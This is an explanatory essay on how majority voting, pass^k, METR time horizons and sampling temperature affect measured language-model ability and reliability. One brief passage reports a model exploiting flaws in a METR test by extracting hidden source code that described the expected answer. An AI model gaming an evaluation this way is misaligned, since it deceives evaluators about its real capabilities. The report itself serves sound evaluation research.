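When someone samples 40 answers to a problem and has no verifier, the simplest way to choose one is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer even if it makes up less than half of the total. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called this method self-consistency and tested it on school arithmetic, among other tasks.

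They put eight worked examples in the prompt, so that the model would write out its reasoning, and drew 40 outputs per problem. A program then read the number after "The answer is" in each output and counted the votes. In one problem, a woman sells her nine spare eggs at $2 each, and every chain of reasoning that ends in $18 is a vote for $18, however it got there. Wang and colleagues expected sound reasoning to keep arriving at the same answer and faulty reasoning to scatter. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, the vote beat greedy decoding for every model:

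| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 percent | 7.3 percent |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 percent | 27.7 percent |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 percent | 74.4 percent |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 percent | 78.0 percent |

Giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned higher probability didn't help, because PaLM's right and wrong outputs had nearly the same probability per token. PaLM scored 74.1 percent with this weighting.

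### Two possible answers

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries that explains when a vote works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one juror is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of jurors and approaches 1. With k votes it is

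P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

If each answer has a probability p of 0.6 of being right, the majority of three votes is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 98 percent. If p is 0.4, the figures are 35 and 2 percent. So with two possible answers, the threshold for p is one half, and Dragoi and colleagues equate accuracy by strict majority with Cover@0.5. The match is exact only for a very large number of votes. With five votes, the majority is still right 41 percent of the time when p is 0.45, and when p is 0.51, it takes about 10,000 votes to reach 98 percent.

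It is hard to defend the assumption that human jurors make errors independently. If a witness lies convincingly, the jurors who heard the witness will tend to be wrong together, even if they never speak to each other. One could treat the evidence as fixed and ask whether the jurors' remaining errors are independent. But then competence, the assumption that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, fails when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, since the assumptions that make independence plausible make competence implausible.

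Language models have a simpler version of the same problem. Repeated samples from one prompt are independent, but they all share the prompt and the weights, and on some problems these make a particular mistake more likely than the right answer. Voting therefore can't bring such a model to 100 percent on a benchmark, even if it averages 65 percent, which would seem good for a juror. With two possible answers, its accuracy tends, as the number of votes grows, towards the share of problems on which p, the probability that a sample is correct, is above one half, plus half the share on which p is exactly one half.

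### Many possible answers

An arithmetic problem has more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this case. If voters choose independently and with the same probabilities, and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer becomes almost certain to win as the number of voters grows.

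In the second example, the remaining 15 percent of outputs are spread across answers too rare to win the vote. The last two columns give the approximate chance that the vote is right.

| Probability of the right answer | Probabilities of its rivals | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 80 percent | over 99 percent |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 29 percent | 4 percent |
| 0.10 | thirty rivals at 0.03 each | 80 percent | over 99 percent |

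The first two models have the same success probability, but voting makes one more accurate and the other less accurate. Pass@k is the same for both, reaching 99.4 percent after ten tries and tending to 1. The third model is right only a quarter as often as the second, yet with enough samples the vote nearly always gets its problem right. So no single threshold for p determines whether voting for the most common answer works. Any p above one half is enough, but below that the result depends on how the errors are spread among the wrong answers.

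A model can therefore get better at answering a question once and worse at answering it by majority vote. Suppose the third model makes many different slips in calculation, and training removes most of them but leaves it misreading the question in one way. Its p might rise from 0.10 to 0.40 while the probability of the wrong answer produced by the misreading rises to 0.45. A single answer is then four times as likely to be right as before, but a vote of 1,000 will now usually give the wrong answer.

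The number of votes needed depends on the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound on the vote's accuracy in which the number of votes is multiplied by the square of this lead. Halving the lead therefore requires roughly four times as many votes for the same guarantee.

Counting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. In the first example, suppose the right answer is one half, and the model writes it as "1/2" half the time and as "0.5" the other half. A program that compares only the text will count two answers at 0.20 each, and both will lose to the rivals at 0.30. Numbers are easy to convert to a standard form, but two correct proofs or essays will hardly ever match word for word. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems with a fixed set of answers, though they suggest it could be extended to other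 text given a good test of whether two outputs agree. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) avoids counting for open-ended tasks. The model reasons in several parallel runs, and the software averages their token scores to write a single answer.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions by majority vote. On high-school physics, accuracy rose with the first few votes and then fell. They attribute this to benchmarks mixing easy questions, where the model's most common answer is right, with hard ones, where it is wrong. More votes raise accuracy on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones, at different rates.

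Suppose that every task has two possible answers, and that p is 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.4 on the other half:

| Votes | Tasks with p = 0.9 | Tasks with p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 percent | 40.0 percent | 65.0 percent |
| 3 | 97.2 percent | 35.2 percent | 66.2 percent |
| 5 | 99.1 percent | 31.7 percent | 65.4 percent |
| No limit | 100 percent | 0 percent | 50 percent |

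Going from k to k + 2 votes changes the chance of a right answer by

C(k, (k + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((k+1)/2) × (2p − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 on the easy tasks and 0.24 on the hard ones, so the gains shrink much faster than the losses. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy tasks and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones, but going from three to five raises it by only 1.9 and lowers it by 3.5. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes, which gives 2.8 here, or three when rounded. If p were further from one half on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, accuracy could instead fall first and rise later.

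Votes by a model acting as a judge show the two groups separately. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B decide, yes or no, whether other models' work met various criteria. The judge was right more often than not on 80 percent of the criteria, and voting brought its accuracy on those close to 100 percent. On the others, its accuracy fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five and zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because the same nine runs were used to sort the criteria into groups, but the theorem predicts the earlier fall.

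An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 hard science questions with four options. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other, although their average accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points. These percentages make voting look more harmful than it was. Nearly all of the votes used all 64 answers, so each was either right or wrong, and voting counted as lowering accuracy wherever the right answer appeared at least once but didn't win. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 64 tries on almost every question. If p is the share of answers to a question that were right, a lost vote lowered accuracy on that question by p and a won vote raised it by 1 − p. The average rose because p was usually small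 where the vote was lost.

### Voting with newer models

Models now make few errors in school arithmetic for a vote to correct, and the same may be true of harder problems. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the competition problems of MATH-500. It scored 98 percent with one sample and 99.6 percent with 15, at about 15 times the cost. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this wasn't a plain count of votes. The smaller Flash-Lite improved up to about ten samples and dipped slightly after 15. Loo thinks extra samples add stray errors to problems the model already solves. In a plain vote, those errors shouldn't lower the score, because a rare error becomes less likely to win as votes are added. The dip may be chance, since there were only 250 problems, or a fault of the second model.

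Majority voting still helps on problems that models often get wrong. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.6 percent on the BRUMO 2025 mathematics contest with one try per problem and 86.7 percent with a majority vote over 512 answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. A majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one in only 43 percent of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have helped in the rest.

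Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the votes. Eight more answers from the same model rarely changed the result, as one would expect, since they come from the same distribution and the most common answer is usually the same. Having the model write eight programs to compute the answer worked better. Requiring at least six programs to give the same alternative answer before replacing the voted one corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

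Reasoning might make voting less useful by concentrating a model's errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't change the weights. For the smaller model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The rate rose for both models on all five benchmarks. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase isn't just due to reasoning leaving harder problems unsolved.

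Concentrated errors seem to do little harm in practice, because reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the spread of errors matters. With reasoning, the share of problems with fewer than half of eight answers right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. Across all eight models in the study, a vote of eight on MATH-500 gained 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 for those that didn't, but both gains removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. When fewer than half of the answers were right, the vote was still right 9.8 percent of the time with reasoning and 14.4 percent without. The lower rate with reasoning is what one would expect if concentrated errors do harm, but the difference could be chance.

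### Whether the model can solve it or only the vote can

In February 2025 the company xAI reported that its model Grok 3 had scored 93.3 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, that score came from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, and the model scored 77.3 percent with a single attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini had a reported score of 86.6 percent, so Grok 3 was ahead only when its answers were decided by vote. An OpenAI employee publicly questioned the comparison.

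There is a good case for crediting the model with the answers it gets right by majority vote. Counting votes adds no information about the problem, as a verifier would, so whatever favours the right answer must come from the model and its prompt. A program that chose among the possible answers with equal probability would gain nothing from voting. We would also say that a pupil can do a sum if she gets it right by working it out five times and handing in her most frequent answer.

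However, the model with a success probability of 0.10 gives a wrong answer nine times out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary reliability condition. The pupil's case differs because she does the checking herself, while someone else has to run the model 100 times and count the answers. Winning a vote also doesn't always show knowledge of the subject. On multiple-choice tests a model may pick an option because of its position, and Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent.

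As with a model and its unit tests, it is clearer to treat the model and the vote as one system with its own success probability. For the model with thirty wrong answers at 0.03 each, that probability is about 0.8 with 100 votes, compared with 0.1 for the model alone. Anyone who claims that the system can solve the problem should state how many votes they are assuming. The 0.8 applies to customers whose product takes the vote before it replies, and the 0.1 applies to those who get a single output.

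## Agents that must succeed every time

Evaluators use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, for work where a failed attempt can't be discarded before it does harm. Someone who runs unit tests on 100 programs can throw the bad ones away, but an agent that has cancelled the wrong order can't take the attempt back, and the next customer with the same request will also expect it to get things right.

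*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a test in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline. In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent is given the company's rules and can read and change its database, but it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see.

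When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result, which here is a return of the bottle and nothing else. It also checks that the agent told the customer the sums she asked about. The program can be too lenient, because it would also pass an agent that broke the shop's rules by returning the bottle before she confirmed.

### Eight successes in a row

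If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them succeed with probability p^k:

| Success probability p | All 8 attempts succeed | All 100 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 43 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 99 percent | 92 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.2 percent | 90 percent |
| 99.999 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent |

An agent with a success probability of 0.9 will probably fail at least one of eight customers who make the same request. Like pass@k, pass^k is an average of Cover@τ over different thresholds, but its mean threshold is k/(k + 1), or 89 percent for k = 8.

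Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, only 9 of the 45 groups of eight leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.2. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, as it does for pass@k, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that for pass^k the estimate is too high on average. If p is 0.9, this estimate of pass^8 averages 0.55 over many repetitions of the ten runs, while the correct value is 0.43.

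In 2024, the best agent Yao and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If it had succeeded 61 percent of the time on every task, pass^8 would have been 2 percent. The real figure was higher because the agent completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Differences between tasks raise pass^k above the value calculated from the average success rate, and lower pass@k below it.

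The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between runs probably came from what the customer said. The success probability here depends on both the agent and the customer, and it might change if the customer were chattier or vaguer.

Requiring every attempt to succeed is severe when k is large, since one failure in 100 attempts counts as much as 100 failures. G-Pass@k, which Junnan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the evaluator choose what share of the k attempts must succeed. Requiring all of them gives pass^k, and requiring only one gives pass@k. With eight attempts and p = 0.9, the score is 43 percent if all eight must succeed but 96 percent if six are enough. Lowering the requirement from eight to six also lowers the mean threshold from 89 to 67 percent. Six successes in eight might be acceptable to a shop that can apologise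 for its mistakes, but not to a pharmacy.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, and separately tested the models with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

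Even the newest models often failed on tasks they had already solved. Most handled tool failures well, but rewording a request lowered many models' scores. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. Their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success on a task, so it is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on every task, outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when p reaches 0.9. At those three values of p, pass^5 is 0.001 percent, 3 percent and 59 percent. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so this can't explain the whole gap. But pass^k is the better measure for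 a company that wants every customer to get the right refund, because outcome consistency is also high for an agent that consistently gets refunds wrong.

Errors in the test also matter more when the standard is high. If 2 percent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can average 99 percent on it. An earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

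### More runs or more tasks

With only 26 tasks, an agent's score depends partly on which tasks happened to be in the test. Milletarì and Kundu separate this from the variation between runs. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

v/M + w/(M × N),

where v is the variance of p across tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p). Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose there are 20 tasks, drawn from a population where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error is 11 percentage points with one run per task and 6.8 with 20 runs, and no number of runs can bring it below 6.5.

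An evaluator who treats repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks will be much too confident. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave 2.5 points.

The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. An evaluator needs more runs to show that an agent reliably handles these 26 requests. Showing that it can serve airline customers in general requires more tasks, and they have to resemble what customers ask for.

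Milletarì and Kundu applied their method to Thinkingbox, a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. Pass@5 and pass@20 showed no clear change, while pass^k rose more noticeably. The training therefore seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

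The agent got worse at some tasks even though its average success rates rose. In banking support, the success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28, though only 46 of these changes were too large to put down to chance. A bank that used the agent mainly for one of the tasks that got worse would have been better off with the old model.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports how long a task an agent can do at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually takes several times less. METR mostly uses software tasks. For most of them, it pays professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts.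 It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of t reduces it by β, which divides the odds by e^β. When p is one half, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.386. The 50 percent horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/β) times as long as the 80 percent horizon.

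METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is about 5.5, which means that each doubling of task length divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. The figures for OpenAI's earlier o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

Horizons have grown a lot since then, and so has the uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there are few long tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

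Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, which are based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

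The 80 percent horizon may be a weaker measure of reliability than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all 26 models predicted held-out results better than a separate β for each. With a single β, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so the 50 percent horizon determines the 80 percent horizon. Growth in the 80 percent horizon then shows that models can do longer tasks, but not that the gap between the two horizons is closing.

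Nguyen and Fithian got an even better fit by letting the curve bend. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way within that range. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes falls inside it.

### Half the tasks or half the runs

A model with a 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks could succeed in half the runs of each task, like model A in the discussion of the concrete block, or in every run of half the tasks, like model B. METR says actual results fall somewhere between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

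This makes a large difference to anyone who needs repeated success. If GPT-5's success probability were one half on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4 percent. If it were one on a third of the tasks, zero on another third and one half on the rest, pass^8 would be about 33 percent. Users who know which tasks are in the reliable third could give the agent only those.

"Always" here probably means six times out of six, which isn't strong evidence about any single task. An agent with a 61 percent chance of success would succeed six times in a row one time in 20. But it would be very unlikely to do so on a third of the tasks, so GPT-5's success probability must have been much higher than 61 percent on most of those tasks.

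Tasks that an agent can't do at all also limit its horizon at higher success rates. If it always fails a quarter of ten-minute tasks, it can't average 80 percent at that length, even if it always completes the rest. The 80 percent horizon therefore depends heavily on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyzes METR's results with a different statistical model, argues that the 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

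### Near-certainty as a condition for "can"

METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that estimate isn't very reliable because 99 percent is so far from the success rates the curve was meant for.

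There is a good case for saying that an agent can do something only if it almost never fails. Hardly anyone would say that a pilot who crashes one landing in ten can land a plane. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures, since an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with 99 percent accuracy gets 100 of them wrong. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent accurate before reliability stops being an issue. They doubt that language model agents are on track to reach that level.

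But by that standard, people can do very few difficult things. According to Epoch AI, people succeed only about 73 percent of the time on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that typically take a person under two minutes, yet nobody concludes that people can't use computers. METR's human experts sometimes failed too, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for those failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

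This reply is convincing about the word "can", which doesn't require near-certainty in most of its uses. The pilot example works because a crash is so much worse than a failed computer task. An employer could instead hold an agent to the standard it would accept from a person doing the same job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models this way on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees.

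Comparing an agent's failure rate with people's can still mislead, because people who get stuck often say so and ask for help. If an agent fails on 10 percent of requests but recognises nine in ten of those failures and passes them to a human, only 1 percent of requests end in a wrong result. Pass^k does not measure this benefit. Agents in τ-bench can transfer a customer to a human, but the transfer counts as a failure if the task required changing an order.

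Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. On GAIA, however, their confidence is no better at separating right results from wrong ones, so an agent can't yet be trusted to tell which cases it should hand over. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be good enough to draft refunds for a clerk to approve, but not to issue them unsupervised.

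## One model at several temperatures

Anyone who runs a language model must choose a temperature or accept someone else's choice. Changing the temperature can move the success probability p from zero to one, even with the same weights and prompt. If we sample one model on one prompt at temperatures 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, we may get four different success rates, and it isn't obvious which of them measures what the model can do.

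### How temperature changes a single choice

If token k has the score sₖ, its probability at temperature T is

P(k) = e^(sₖ/T) / Σ e^(sᵢ/T), summed over every token i in the vocabulary.

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At other temperatures it is equivalent to raising each token's ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, which favours the most likely token, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which brings them closer together.

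Suppose solving a problem depends on one choice between two tokens, and the right one has probability 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability is 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.31. At temperature 2, it is 0.45. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the more probable token, here the wrong one, and the model never solves the problem. If the right token has probability 0.6 at temperature 1 instead, greedy decoding solves the problem every time.

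A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point. At temperature 1, the last column of the table gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and its rival 0.59, and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among 10,000 other tokens.

| Temperature | Right token starts at 0.4 | Right token starts at 0.6 | 0.4, with 10,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
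| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Greedy decoding reduces a model's degree of ability to a yes or no, which can be a poor guide to that degree. Suppose a problem requires ten choices between two tokens, and the model must get all of them right. If the right token has a probability of 0.6 each time, the model solves the problem in 0.6 percent of runs at temperature 1, but always solves it with greedy decoding. If the right token has a probability of 0.6 in nine of the choices and 0.4 in the other, the model succeeds in 0.4 percent of runs at temperature 1 and never with greedy decoding. The success rates at temperature 1 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, yet a greedy test would suggest that the model can solve one problem and can't solve the other.

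To keep unsuitable tokens out, many evaluators use top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The software keeps the most probable tokens, as few as are needed for their probabilities to add up to at least a chosen threshold, and draws only from those. Chen and colleagues set this threshold to 0.95 for all their sampling from Codex. In the example, the two sensible tokens have a combined probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, so a threshold of 0.95 removes all 10,000 others.

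The cut can also remove the right token. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.96 and the right one has 0.04, the wrong token reaches the 0.95 threshold by itself, so the right one is removed. The success rate then falls from 4 percent to zero, and more tries would not help. Without a cut, every text has some chance of appearing at every temperature above zero, so a problem that is solvable at one of these temperatures is in principle solvable at all of them.

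### The best temperature for one try and for a hundred

The best temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. Chen and colleagues found that one Codex model did best at 0.2 when it had one try per problem and at 0.8 when it had 100. For the version with extra training on self-contained functions, the best temperature was 0 for one try and 1 for 100. Samples drawn at a higher temperature vary more, and pass@k requires only one of them to be right.

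Suppose a test has two problems, each decided by one choice between two tokens. At temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 0.9 on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one.

| Temperature | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average, one try | Average, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100 percent | 0 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 99 percent | 1 percent | 50 percent | 56 percent |
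| 1 | 90 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | 75 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | 97 percent |

The average success rate for one try stays the same, because the hard problem gains exactly what the easy one loses. With ten tries, the chance of solving the hard problem at least once rises a lot, while the chance for the easy one barely falls.

Unsuitable tokens limit how much raising the temperature can help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. Temperature can also make a large difference when the model has only one attempt. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), Codex scored 38.8 percent on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.2 but 22.4 percent at the default of 1.

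On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was much steadier. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 questions ten times each. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, they found no statistically significant change in any model's average accuracy. Above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly. By about 1.6, its text was incoherent and its accuracy was zero, lower than random guessing would have scored.

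The averages stayed steady across temperatures, but results on individual questions changed. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5's answers to a given question were all right or all wrong, while at higher temperatures they were mixed, as in the two-problem example. Renze and Guven recommended temperature zero for solving problems because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering the average. That is sensible for getting one answer to each question, but bad for measuring how close the model came to getting a question right.

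### Rare successes at particular temperatures

Ten attempts per question are too few to reveal rare successes. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 samples per problem at each temperature above zero. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B, the model they examined most closely, again varied little with temperature. But the models solved some hard problems only at certain temperatures. When a problem counted as solved if any temperature produced a right answer, the share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher than with 0.6 alone.

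The combined count used about 12 times as many samples, so some increase was likely anyway. Chance could also explain some of the differences between temperatures. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B solved a contest problem in two of 1,024 tries at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its probability of success on each try were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would have a 14 percent chance of failing every time at 0.9.

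A comparison with equal numbers of samples is more convincing. Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per problem at a single temperature for the 30 problems of AIME 2025. After GPT-5 checked the reasoning and excluded lucky guesses, the model had solved no more problems than with 1,024 samples. When the 13,312 samples were spread over different temperatures, the model solved two more.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p changes with temperature on each question. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all the curves either started at 1 at temperature zero and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell, like the last column of the first table. Some questions with the second kind of curve were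 easy. The peak was at a temperature very close to zero, so the model needed only a little randomness to avoid its usual wrong answer.

Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if p at that temperature is at least half of its peak. The efficient range narrows slowly as questions get harder. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some numbers of tries, but its advantage was much smaller when the single temperature was adjusted to the number of tries. One well-chosen temperature is therefore nearly as good as a mixture for a model's score on a whole benchmark. Temperature still matters for a claim about one hard problem, because the model may succeed a few times at one temperature and never at another.

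### Sharpening whole answers

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of likely tokens, but not necessarily of likely answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that these two effects are the same.

To adapt their example, suppose that one opening token leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares and rescales the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, so the likeliest answer falls to 0.31. Greedy decoding never produces that answer, because it always picks the other opening. If we instead square the probabilities of the complete answers, we get 0.16 for the likeliest and 0.04 for each of the others, and rescaling raises the likeliest to 0.57.

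This helps only if the most likely text is right. If the three answers at 0.2 were the same correct solution worded three ways, squaring whole texts would lower the success rate from 0.60 to 0.43. A majority vote would avoid this problem because it would count the three wordings as one answer.

There are too many possible answers to list them all and raise each one's probability to a power, so Karan and Du approximate the result with a method called power sampling. They used the fourth power, the whole-answer counterpart of a temperature of 0.25. The software generates an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it rewrites the answer from a random earlier position, then keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the model. It does this ten times per block. For answers of average length on MATH-500, the method generates nearly nine times as many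 tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training or verifier.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 percent | 32.9 percent |
| Low temperature | 69.0 percent | 51.2 percent |
| Power sampling | 74.8 percent | 57.3 percent |
| After reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5 percent | 53.7 percent |

Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason much better than the usual sampling methods show. The table supports this, but most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature. On MATH-500, that alone closed two thirds of the gap between the base model and the trained one. Any comparison that gives base and reasoning models one try per problem therefore depends heavily on the temperature used for the base model.

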